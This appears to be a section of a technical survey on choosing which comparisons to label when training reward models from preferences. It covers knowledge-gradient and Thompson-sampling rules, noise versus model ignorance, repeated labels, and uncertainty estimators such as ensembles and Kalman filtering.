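Suppose the learner must choose between K's two items. The first has a 64% chance of winning the comparison, and a win would raise the estimated gap from 0.5 to 0.92. A loss would lower it to −0.23, and the learner would switch to the second item, for an expected gain of 0.23 over keeping the first. Averaged over both answers, the expected gain, or knowledge gradient, is 0.084. For J, a loss would lower the estimated gap only from 0.05 to 0.042. The learner would choose the same item whatever the answer, so the knowledge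 gradient is zero, as it is for L.

Zero is too low a value for J, because a thousand labels together might well change the choice. The knowledge gradient has the same weakness as information gain when used as a stopping rule, because it accounts for only the next label.

Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six mathematical functions with two to seven inputs, using only comparisons between points to find where each function is highest. After a small starting set, each method chose 100 comparisons, and the results are averages over 20 runs. When noise made 10% of answers wrong for pairs from the top 1% of the domain, the knowledge gradient beat random selection and two other rules on five of the six functions. When that error rate was 30%, it still outperformed nearly all the alternatives. One of those alternatives, a standard rule for numerical measurements that had not been adapted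 to comparisons, was also competitive.

The other competitor was EUBO, which requests the pair whose better item has the highest expected score. For two items, that score is the higher estimate plus the expected loss from the table, so K gets a bonus of 0.198. EUBO picks the same pairs as the knowledge gradient would if answers contained no noise. It also gives a high score to a pair of nearly identical items near the top, because both are good. In one two-dimensional test, it ended up comparing points that were very close together, while the knowledge gradient placed its points on either side of the estimated peak to learn the slope.

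After 50 comparisons in that test, EUBO came slightly closer to the maximum than the knowledge gradient did, with a shortfall of 0.0182 compared with 0.0191. The answers had no noise, but the knowledge gradient was calculated as if they did, so it avoided comparing close points more than it should have. A search for the best item needs an assumed noise level that is about right in order to avoid near-ties by the right amount.

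### Choosing among a chatbot's drafts

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to use a model's ignorance when the goal is to pick a good answer. The "infomax" rule, like BayesGURO, requests the pair whose predicted probability varies most. Double Thompson sampling draws a reward model from the posterior and takes the answer it scores highest, then does the same with a second model. If the two answers are the same, the learner redraws the second model up to 30 times before falling back on a random answer.

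Suppose the model scores three drafts. It gives draft 1 a score of 5 with no uncertainty, and it estimates a score of 0 for drafts 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Infomax compares drafts 2 and 3 because that outcome is the most uncertain, although the chatbot would never send either. Double Thompson sampling always includes draft 1 in the comparison because every plausible reward model ranks it first.

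In the experiments, a small language model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the learner chose two of them for comparison. A reward model built on a much larger language model simulated the human raters. Its labels were noisy, and it gave the same label to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had the learned reward model choose the best of 100 new answers, then counted how often the simulated raters preferred that answer to an ordinary one from the small model.

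Infomax did very well at first but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information regardless of whether it helped to find good answers. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

Double Thompson sampling will request a comparison between two nearly tied answers when both might be the best, but not when both are poor. For one prompt, the simulated raters preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time, a reward gap of only 0.3. After 40,000 labels in total, the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling scored the preferred answer higher. A model trained with a rule that favours high-scoring answers but does not track uncertainty scored the other answer higher.

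### Training a policy

A policy is the rule a robot or language model uses to choose what to do. The policy changes during training, and so do the items the reward model has to score.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, argue that a robot can waste labels on old behaviour. Each training step adjusts the policy using rewards for the movements it currently makes, so better scores for movements it has abandoned do nothing for that step. DUO chooses comparisons in three stages:

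1. It calculates how probable the actions in each stored trajectory are under the current policy. It samples from the trajectories that score above average, favouring the most probable, and cuts them into short segments to form pairs.
2. It discards every pair for which all the networks in an ensemble pick the same winner. It ranks the rest by the distance between the highest and lowest predicted probability, a measure of ignorance.
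3. It groups the top pairs by how the predicted difference in reward changes from moment to moment, and requests one typical pair from each group.

Like query by committee, the second stage does not select comparison C. This may matter little if the learner only has to identify which movement is better.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven simulated tasks, three involving walking or running and four involving handling objects. They ran each task five times and used a program to supply the labels. DUO matched or beat five existing methods on nearly all the tasks. It did slightly worse than one of them, QPA, on a running task, and on a walking task when the program sometimes gave wrong labels. QPA also concentrates on recent behaviour, so these two results aren't evidence against policy relevance. Removing any one of DUO's three stages made it perform worse.

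They also tried DUO with one human user, who wanted a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. After 150 comparisons, the robot did this in all ten trials. After the same number of comparisons with an older method, it could hardly stand. The difference was large, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single participant who already knew the task.

With language models, a simpler way to keep comparisons relevant is to have the current policy write the candidates. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the latest language model wrote 16 answers, and infomax chose two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this matched a conventional system that used 200,000, all on answers from the original, untrained policy.

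Infomax had lost to double Thompson sampling in earlier experiments by a partly overlapping team, but in those experiments a fixed model wrote all the answers. When the policy improves, its worst answers drop out of the pool, so infomax has fewer chances to waste labels on them. This may explain infomax's success here, although Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling. Part of the gain came from the frequent updates, since the same system with random pairs did much better than the conventional one. The raters were again simulated, and the same simulator judged the final results. The headline projection of a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels extends a fitted curve well beyond the data.

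Keeping the comparisons close to the policy also affects how much harm biased judges do, a problem for a later section.

### When a good reward model and a good chatbot need different data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests the effect of purpose more directly, because it uses the same comparisons for two jobs. Thirty language models answered each prompt from an existing collection, and a selection rule picked two of the answers. Another language model scored each of the two from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. The researchers then used the finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to train a language model with direct preference optimization.

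The table shows how much training on each dataset improved results over the starting model. The reward-model column is the score on a standard benchmark, and the last column averages four tests of the trained language model. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for the reward model and 0.008 for the language model as too small to count.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Reward model | Language model |
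|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap that is still plausible | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| MaxMin | Judge's best and worst of all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DRTS | One sampled reward model's favourite, another's least favourite | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Infomax | Most uncertain predicted probability | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| UltraFeedback | Judge's best of four, with one of the other three | +0.287 | +0.036 |
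| Random | Any two answers | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| MaxMinLCB | Likely winner and its strongest challenger | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two sampled reward models' favourites | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Infomax comes fourth for the reward model and ties for last for the language model. Even its 0.019 lead over random selection in the reward-model column is within the margin. DeltaQwen goes from last for the reward model to first for the language model. Its lead in the final column comes entirely from one test, AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, DeltaQwen averages +0.077 and DRTS averages +0.083.

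The rules that did well for the language model all choose pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. By the argument from Fisher information, the labels for such pairs provide almost no information, because anyone could guess them. DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's answer is better instead of using a judge. Its success suggests that direct preference optimization benefits from these pairs mainly as examples of what to write and what to avoid. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives a similar explanation, that a large gap in quality provides a less noisy training signal than a comparison between two strong answers.

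This also helps to explain why double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection here after winning in the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues. Their reward model only had to pick the best of many answers from one language model, whereas the answers here came from thirty models of very different quality. Double Thompson sampling tended to pair two strong answers. A reward model trained on such pairs gets few examples of bad writing, and a language model trained on them gets little contrast between the two answers.

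The number of comparisons needed also depended on whether they trained a language model or a reward model. Between 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The reward model improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset.

### Will the data still be useful later?

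The main objection to choosing comparisons for one purpose is that labels often outlast the model that people collected them for. Double Thompson sampling gathers few labels on poor answers, and DUO gathers few on movements that the current policy rarely makes. If a later model produces those answers or movements, its reward model will have few relevant labels to train on.

DeltaQwen's two results are the clearest evidence for it. Its data also did much worse when the researchers replaced direct preference optimization with IPO or SimPO, two other methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. But DRTS and DeltaUCB also select for large gaps, and their data was among the best for the reward model and for all three training methods. They draw on all thirty models, while DeltaQwen always compares the same two. DeltaQwen's narrow range of answers therefore looks like a bigger problem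 than selecting for large gaps.

The training method also affected how well other rules performed. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did far better with IPO and SimPO than with direct preference optimization when the dataset was large. Someone who judged double Thompson sampling by the table alone might have dropped it too early.

The researchers repeated the main experiment with three other sets of prompts, the largest containing 272,000. DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better language models than the original preference data in every case. But Skywork, an existing dataset curated specifically for training reward models, produced better reward models than either method did on the same prompts. So did a mixture that contained Skywork, again compared on its own prompts.

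All these tests reused the data soon after collection, with the same starting model and answers from the same period. None of these studies included the harder test of collecting comparisons for one policy and using them to score the answers of a much stronger one.

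## Can noise and ignorance be told apart from the labels?

Every selection rule that discounts noise needs an estimate of it, which often can't be obtained from the labels alone. If a judge has reliability β and two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the first answer wins with probability σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). Doubling β and halving every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons can determine only the product β(r₁ − r₂), not the judge's reliability and the scale of the rewards separately.

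With a single judge, setting β to 1 only chooses a unit for the rewards, unless the learner has a prior over the size of the reward gaps. In that case, β also affects how the learner divides its uncertainty between noise and ignorance. Suppose that, before the learner has any labels, its prior over reward gaps is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, it attributes 0.86 bits of its uncertainty about a new label to noise and 0.14 bits to ignorance, while with β = 5 it attributes 0.35 bits to noise and 0.65 bits to ignorance.

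Labels for 1,000 unrelated pairs, one label each, would not help the learner choose between these assumptions, because the first item wins about half the time under both. Two labels for each pair would help a great deal, because they should agree about 59% of the time if β = 1 and about 85% if β = 5. But the agreement rate determines only β multiplied by the typical gap, so the unit stays arbitrary.

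### What a second label adds

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with coins. A predictor that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to distinguish two kinds of coin, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If each coin is flipped only once, the two cases produce the same data. The paper cites a general result by Rina Foygel Barber (2020) that, with one label per input, nobody can tell how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones without making assumptions about the process that produces the labels.

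Preference models can estimate noise from single labels because they make such assumptions. One label for each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 images gives a Bradley–Terry model 50 times as many labels as it has free scores. If every possible ordering of the images contradicts many labels, the model fits small gaps between scores, which means it predicts noisy answers. In effect, it uses labels on other pairs in place of repeated labels on the same pair. This fails if the items don't lie on one scale, as with the group whose preferences form a cycle.

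No such substitution is needed when the same comparison is repeated. Suppose a learner treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and then collects labels for one pair.

| Labels so far | Prediction | Noise, variance | Ignorance, variance | Ignorance, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.28 |
| 1 for each item | 50% | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| 10 for each item | 50% | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.03 |

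If the labels are evenly split, the prediction and the total variance of 0.25 never change. After n such labels, the variance from ignorance is 1/(4(n + 3)), which falls towards zero as n grows, while the estimate of noise rises by the same amount.

The table still depends on the assumption that all values of p were equally plausible at the start, but the average noise over many comparisons can be estimated without it. Two independent labels for the same pair differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the noise measured as variance. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average noise, whatever model is later fitted to the data.

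### How often people agree

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement among labelers of language-model answers at 60% to 75%. If those figures describe two randomly chosen labelers who each pick one of two answers, the average noise variance is between 0.125 and 0.20. A model that knows nothing about a pair starts with a total variance of 0.25, so if it sees only the two answers, between half and four fifths of its initial uncertainty would remain however many labels it received.

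An agreement rate doesn't show which comparisons are noisy. A rate of 75% could arise because the better answer wins 85% of the time in every pair, or because people are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect model would match 85% of labels in the first case and 75% in the second. The difference matters a lot for active learning, because in the second case new labels on half the pool would add nothing to a model that already predicts the ties correctly.

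A third label for each pair would not distinguish the two descriptions. The labels would split two to one in 37.5% of pairs under both, because that rate, like the agreement rate, depends only on the average of p(1 − p). But with four labels per pair, 9% of pairs would split two to two under the first description and 19% under the second.

Several datasets now have more than one label per comparison. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train on four of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) and report that human annotators or language-model judges split their votes on a substantial fraction of comparisons. They also cite work showing that annotators with different backgrounds often disagree about the same pair of answers. So some of the split votes probably reflect differences in taste, which labelers' identities could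 help predict.

Standard practice discards this information by keeping only the majority's choice, so a vote of three to two looks the same as a vote of five to none. A soft label instead records the fraction of annotators who chose the first answer. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models with both kinds of label. Majority labels sometimes gave better accuracy but tended to make the predicted probabilities worse. With the PersonalLLM data, the average logarithmic penalty on one benchmark, PPE-P, was 1.25 for majority labels and 0.73 for soft ones. Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.69, so both models were overconfident on this test.

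### Training a model to predict two labels

Johnson and colleagues used the repeated-label idea to train a model. Each training example contains an input and two independent labels for it. The model predicts the first label, then predicts the second after being given the first. If the model has learned the true probability for that input, the first label doesn't help it predict the second, because the labels are independent. If it hasn't, it should use the first label to change its prediction, which Johnson and colleagues call "cheating".

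The size of the change measures ignorance. If p̄ is the model's probability that the first item wins, and p⁺ is its probability of a second win after it has seen one, then

ignorance (variance) = p̄(p⁺ − p̄).

For comparison A, where every plausible setting predicts 50%, one win doesn't change the prediction, so the formula gives zero. For comparison B, with plausible predictions of 90% and 10%, one win should raise the probability of another from 50% to 82%. The formula then gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which equals the variance of p that the posterior gave. The learner can get this value without a posterior if its model is calibrated on pairs of labels, meaning that pairs of outcomes occur as often as the model predicts.

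The formula covers more than the definition of ignorance used so far. It counts every difference between comparisons that the model fails to distinguish, including differences that its form prevents it from representing. It therefore indicates error better than disagreement within a posterior does, but it isn't always better for choosing which comparison to label next. If the model treats two kinds of comparison as the same because it can't represent the feature that separates them, more labels of the same sort won't help.

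Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the prediction at least 95% of the time, where V is the ignorance variance. The bound is loose. When V = 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it allows an error of up to 22 points. It also holds on average over comparisons with the same V, not for each one separately.

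A second result doesn't require a calibrated model and would be easy to apply to an existing reward model. It uses comparisons that the model has not trained on, each labeled twice. Each label is 1 if the first item wins and 0 if it loses. The predicted probability is subtracted from both labels, and the two differences are multiplied. Because the noise in the two labels is independent, it cancels on average, and the mean product equals the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. For example, if the model predicts 50% for a set of comparisons, each one contributes +0.25 when its labels agree and −0.25 when they differ. If half of them agree, the mean is zero and the model was right to predict 50%. If 82% agree, the mean is 0.16 and the model is missing something. Johnson and colleagues use this quantity to correct a model's estimate of its own ignorance when that estimate is too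 low.

The researchers tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 annotators. With so many labels, the true label frequencies are nearly known, so the researchers could compare each method's estimate of its own ignorance with its actual squared error. For their better network, the estimate was 0.054 and the error was 0.052, both summed over the ten classes. For an ensemble of eight networks, trained on the same two labels per image but as separate examples, the estimate was 0.014 and the error was 0.053. After the researchers added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image, the pair predictor's estimate rose to 0.153, close to its error of 0.150. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014, although its error had grown to 0.148.

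This is strong evidence that the pairing contains the information and that ordinary training doesn't use it. But labelling photographs is easier than comparing long answers, and the pair predictors sometimes overfit and produced negative variances, which the researchers had to discourage with a penalty.

### Repeat a comparison or request a new one?

Each repeated comparison uses a label that could have gone to a new one. Suppose pairs are unrelated and every value of p is equally plausible at the start. The first label for a pair then reduces the expected variance from ignorance by 0.028, the second by 0.014 and the third by 0.008. To reduce total ignorance about such pairs fastest, a learner should therefore request one label for every pair before requesting a second for any of them.

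Repeats don't become the better choice when pairs share parameters. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, a second label for the same pair carries as much Fisher information as the first, but about the same combination of parameters. A new pair with a similar gap and different features provides information about other parameters too. Melo and colleagues found a related problem in batches of comparisons for language models, where choosing by information gain alone selected near-duplicates. They added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen, and the resulting method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on one dataset of human preferences and 68% fewer on another. Near-duplicates in a batch aren't quite the same as deliberate repeats, but in both cases the labels give overlapping information about the parameters.

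Repeat labels are useful because they provide information that new comparisons can't. With 500 pairs labelled twice and a disagreement rate of 35%, the estimate of average noise is 0.175 with a standard error of 0.011. This is precise enough to detect a badly wrong noise term in a model, and the second labels use only 5% of a budget of 10,000. Estimating the noise of each pair separately takes far more labels. After 20 evenly split labels, the learner's estimate of one pair's p still has a standard deviation of 0.10.

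Most experiments on this allocation concern classification. *ActiveLab* (2023) uses a single score to decide whether the next label should go to a new example or to one that already has labels, and it works with any classifier and any number of annotators. Gruber and colleagues say this kind of relabeling treats disagreement as error. That objection has force for preferences because, if the true split is 50–50, more labels will never produce a consensus, and a rule that keeps relabeling until one appears will spend its budget on the comparisons with the least to resolve. Gruber and colleagues also cite two studies, from 2022 and 2024, of whether more annotators or more examples help when the aim is to predict the whole distribution of answers, so that a split vote counts as a valid result.

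In 2023, Connor Baumler, Anna Sotnikova and Hal Daumé III proposed a way to choose which examples should get several labels. Their learner predicts how much annotators will disagree about an example, measured as entropy, and compares this with the entropy of its own prediction. It requests labels where the two differ most. For comparison A, both entropies are 1 bit, so the learner doesn't request labels for it. For B, the model's entropy is 1 bit and an accurate forecast of the annotators' entropy would be 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information gain.

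The proposal can detect overconfidence that information gain misses. If the model predicts 99% and annotators are likely to split evenly, the entropies are 0.08 and 1 bit, and the large difference prompts a request. Information gain could miss this because every plausible setting of the parameters might agree on 99%. But comparing entropies can miss cases where the model favors the wrong item. If the model gives the first item a 90% chance and annotators prefer the second item 90% of the time, both entropies are 0.47 bits and the difference is zero. The proposal also needs a forecast of annotator entropy, and learning to make that forecast requires examples with several labels.

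According to *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023), the method used one model for all annotators and improved on learning without selection. *ACTOR* itself gives each annotator separate parameters, which is one of several ways to build more of the separation between noise and ignorance into the model.

### Scores that fluctuate

*RewardUQ* follows the usual practice of placing all the noise in the label, and an interval around each reward represents the model's ignorance. If the intervals are 0.5 to 1.5 for one answer and −0.5 to 0.5 for the other, the probability that the first wins lies between σ(0) = 50% and σ(2) = 88%. Noise doesn't widen the intervals, because the curve σ already accounts for it.

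The drawback of this arrangement is that the model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap. If annotators split 60 to 40 over two answers, the fitted gap is 0.4, whether the answers are similar in quality or very different in a way that divides people. Fang and colleagues confirmed this when they found that a model trained on soft labels had smaller gaps than one trained on majority votes.

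Mean-variance models let the scores themselves fluctuate instead. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed such models in 2024 to deal with what they call hidden context, which means facts that affect an annotator's choice but that the model can't see. If two answers have average scores r₁ and r₂, and their scores fluctuate with standard deviations v₁ and v₂, the first wins with probability

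p = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(v₁² + v₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A controversial answer can now have a high average score and a large v.

The scale problem arises here too, because average scores of 1 and 0 with fluctuations of 0.5 give the same probability, 92%, as averages of 10 and 0 with fluctuations of 5. Fang and colleagues prove in general that comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scores or the common scale of the averages and fluctuations. The Bradley–Terry model has a definite scale only because it fixes the amount of fluctuation in advance.

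In principle, the labels could still reveal the ratios between fluctuations. Five answers form ten pairs, and the model has only eight free numbers to fit them with once the zero point and the scale are fixed. Repeated comparisons among the same few answers could therefore show which of them divide people most. In a typical language-model dataset, however, each answer is compared with only one or a few others, so the network must infer its fluctuation from similar answers. It did this badly when Fang and colleagues trained a mean-variance model on HelpSteer2 without extra information. The model's estimates of average and fluctuation were strongly correlated, and such models performed about as well as Bradley–Terry models on the benchmarks.

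Their remedy is to ask two absolute questions about single answers, such as whether an answer is at least passable and whether it is good. Each question corresponds to a fixed threshold on the score, say 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If an answer clears the upper threshold 50% of the time, its average score is 1. If it also clears the lower one 84% of the time, that average is one standard deviation above 0 on the normal curve, so v is 1. Another answer that clears the upper threshold 50% of the time and the lower one 98% also averages 1, but its average is about two standard deviations above 0, so v is 0.5. The two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, the average and v, and the calculation uses no comparisons.

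With these anchors, reward models trained on MultiPref reached 78% to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 73% for the same model without anchors and 72% for a Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. But on PPE-P, the same Bradley–Terry model scored higher (59.3%) than the anchored version that relied on a small DeepSeek model (58.2%).

Two features of the experiment make it hard to credit the gains to a better separation of quality from noise. First, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, rather than from people, so the anchored models learned from a capable teacher that the other models lacked. Second, each answer received one fixed score, which either cleared a threshold or didn't. Asking again would have produced the same anchor label, so some of what the network learned from anchors as noise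 must be ignorance, meaning its own inability to predict the teacher's score.

The downstream results have a similar problem. Fang and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of several answers and found that subtracting a multiple of v from the average score improved the choice. But changing the zero point or the common scale doesn't change the order of those adjusted scores, so fixing these two quantities, which comparisons can't determine, would not by itself change which answer wins. Fixing them can matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward is weighed against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. There, the anchored models stayed stable, while the mean-variance model without anchors deteriorated as training exploited its errors.

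### A parameter for each person

Repeated labels on the same comparison can show in advance how much of the noise would become ignorance if the model were given each labeler's identity. In the earlier crowd, half the people choose the first answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two labels from different people agree 50% of the time, so the noise for an anonymous model is 0.25. Two labels from the same person agree 82% of the time, so the noise within a person is 0.09. The difference, 0.16, is the part a model with parameters for each person could learn.

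An agreement rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the same person gave both labels. People asked twice may remember and repeat their first choice, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

Giving each judge a separate β also solves part of the scale problem. If one judge picks the better of two answers 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 1 and 2, so the second judge's β is twice the first's. This is true for any reward gap, provided both judges have the same preferences. If they don't, the second judge may like that answer more, and we can tell a steadier judge from one with different tastes only by comparing their choices across many different pairs.

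Wang and Plank tested active learning for classification using networks that share most layers across annotators but have a separate final layer for each one. These networks estimated uncertainty significantly better than networks with a single final layer. Selecting examples by the entropy of the group's predicted answers generally worked well on both datasets and matched the performance of training on all the annotations, while saving 70% of the annotation budget. Whether the saving would carry over to preference data depends on how many labels each person gives.

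*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) argues that group characteristics such as age or nationality, which a model could use when it has few labels from each person, are not enough to capture differences of opinion. Its method represents annotators by the items they labelled and the labels they gave, and it chooses the annotator as well as the item. This choice matters for repeats because a second label on an item is more useful from someone likely to see it differently.

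### Ties and confidence ratings

A forced choice doesn't show why someone hesitated. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives two reasons for hesitation, both old ideas in economics. People can't discern a difference when two options have nearly the same value, and they may hold several conflicting standards of value. Either can produce a 50–50 split. An "about equal" option, like the one that sped up the robot's learning, identifies the first kind of hesitation because people are most likely to use it when the gap in value is near zero. Someone torn between a safe route and a scenic one may not consider them equal, and would need another way to express the conflict.

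Labelers can give more detail by rating their confidence. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) had 13 people each compare 40 pairs of game-controller vibrations and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after every choice. The model converts each rating into a noise level, from 9 for the least confident answers to 0.01 for the most confident. Apart from a small constant for other errors, a reward gap of 1 then means the better vibration has a 54% chance of being chosen at confidence 1, 72% at confidence 3 and nearly 100% at confidence 5. A hesitant answer therefore hardly changes the model's estimates, while a confident one largely determines which vibration it ranks higher.

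The learner gets a person's confidence rating only after choosing and asking a question, so Zhang and colleagues calculate information gain with one fixed noise level for every candidate pair. A learner could try to predict confidence from earlier ratings, but that is another form of the problem of estimating noise.

The model treats a low rating as evidence that the answer is unreliable, whatever the gap. If people are unsure because two vibrations feel almost equally good, the rating is also evidence that the gap is small, and the model discards that evidence. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user always picked the better vibration and gave a confidence rating in proportion to the gap. Every answer was correct, even the hesitant ones, and the ratings measured the gap directly, but the learner used them only to decide how much to trust each choice. A model that also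 gave a probability to each rating at each gap could have learned more from the same 40 answers.

### Learning the split from invented data

Another source of information is synthetic data, whose noise is known because a program generated it. Prior-fitted networks train on huge numbers of synthetic datasets so that they can make predictions from a new dataset in a single step, without further training. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) shows why such a network's prediction doesn't reveal how much of its uncertainty is noise and how much is ignorance. If the network predicts a measurement with a variance of 1, the underlying quantity might have a variance of 0.9 and the measurement error 0.1, or the reverse, or any other two positive amounts that add up to 1. Every such split produces the same bell curve for the measurement, so even a perfect forecast of the measurement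 can't determine the split.

The argument applies to a forecast for one point and doesn't rule out learning to tell noise from ignorance using other structure. Comparisons have the same ambiguity, as A and B showed.

Bergna and colleagues train a network on synthetic data, where both the clean signal and the noise are known. The network learns to predict each separately, as well as their sum. They then choose measurements using only the network's uncertainty about the signal. They adapted two existing networks this way and compared them with versions trained on the same data without the separate targets. The gains were clearest in tuning the settings of machine-learning systems, tested on eight benchmarks with ten runs each, and smaller on five artificial functions.

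The network learns to divide uncertainty into noise and ignorance in data that resemble the invented datasets. A version for preferences would need invented judges, and if those judges never tired, skimmed long answers or disagreed about taste, the training data would give the network no examples from which to learn to recognise such noise in people. Even on the invented data, its noise estimate has a known downward bias when the noise variance is uncertain. The network trains on the logarithm of the variance, so its best guess is a geometric mean. If the variance is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1, the geometric mean is 0.1, while the ordinary average is 0.505.

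## How well do reward models estimate their own ignorance?

Every acquisition function that separates noise from ignorance needs s, the standard deviation of the estimated reward gap, or a set of sampled reward models to calculate it from. If s is wrong, the learner will request the wrong comparisons even with a good acquisition function. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as in the X-ray and driving experiments, the learner can approximate the posterior well. A reward model built from a language model has hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, so its estimate of s is much rougher.

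### Where s comes from

The most common approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much they differ. If five models estimate the gap between two answers at 1.4, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.3, then μ is 0.6 and s is 0.66. Even if the models were random draws from the true posterior, an s calculated from only five would typically be off by about a third, compared with 7% for one calculated from 100.

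To make the models differ, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copy one language model several times and give each copy a new final layer with its own random starting values. They also use bootstrapping, which gives each copy its own version of the data. For each copy, they count each label either twice or not at all, with equal probability, so each copy learns from a different random half of the labels.

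Fine-tuning a whole language model for each member of an ensemble takes a lot of compute. An option that takes less is to freeze the language model and train several small networks, called heads, on its internal representation of each answer. Another option is to train several low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify all the layers. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads or 8 adapters, and adds a penalty that keeps each member close to its own random starting point so that the members stay different.

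Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that the spread of an ensemble's scores for a single answer can overstate its uncertainty about preferences. Suppose one member gives two answers scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them 7 and 6. The standard deviation of each answer's score is 2.8, which suggests high uncertainty, but both members put the gap between the answers at exactly 1. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so members' scores can differ by a constant even when the members agree on every preference.

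Xu and colleagues therefore use a model that takes both answers at once and predicts the gap directly. It is simpler to calculate the gap within each member before measuring the spread across members, which cancels the drift. Gleave and Irving do the equivalent by measuring the variance of the predicted probabilities. *RewardUQ* uses single scores but adds a penalty that keeps them centred on zero.

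Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If the switching continues after training, the same network gives a slightly different score with each new selection, and s is the standard deviation of these scores. The version in *RewardUQ* uses 20 selections. The method does not guarantee that the scores will converge as labels accumulate, and Zhou and Biyik note that researchers dispute how well it approximates a posterior.

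The Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around the best-fitting parameters, gives an exact formula for s when it covers only the final layer. If d is the difference between two answers' features, then

s = √(dᵀH⁻¹d), with H = λI + Σ wᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the labels so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how tightly the weights cluster around zero before any labels are collected. Each wᵢ is p(1 − p), so the sum is the Fisher information from the labels. The value of s is large when the two options in a new comparison differ in ways that those in earlier comparisons did not. Researchers have also applied the approximation to a low-rank adapter, which covers more of the network but takes more computation.

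*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the weights wᵢ, because they change whenever the model does and the learner would have to recalculate the whole sum. This shortcut treats labels for lopsided comparisons and near-ties as equally informative. Suppose a model has one feature, λ is 1, and the learner has 16 labels for pairs that differ by one unit. With the weights, s for another such pair is 0.45 if the earlier pairs were ties and 0.88 if their reward gaps were 4. Without the weights, it is 0.24 in both cases.

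An epistemic neural network takes one or more random numbers as extra input. Each draw makes the network behave like a different reward model, so one network can replace a large ensemble. Ian Osband and colleagues, who introduced these networks, judge them by how well they predict several labels jointly. This test reveals ignorance in the same way as the pairs of labels that Johnson and colleagues used. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an epistemic neural network in their experiments with chatbot drafts.

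Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, is one of the newest estimators, from September 2026. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks a network's parameters, and each label is a measurement:

1. Train the network on a small set of labels and record its parameters after each training step.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the parameters varied most. From then on, describe any network as the last recorded one plus some combination of these directions.
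3. Keep a bell-shaped belief over those 200 numbers. After each new label, move its centre in proportion to how surprising the label was, and narrow its spread.

The reduction to 200 numbers makes the method computationally practical. For a network with 5,000 parameters, a full bell curve needs a table of 25 million variances and covariances, while one over 200 directions needs 40,000.

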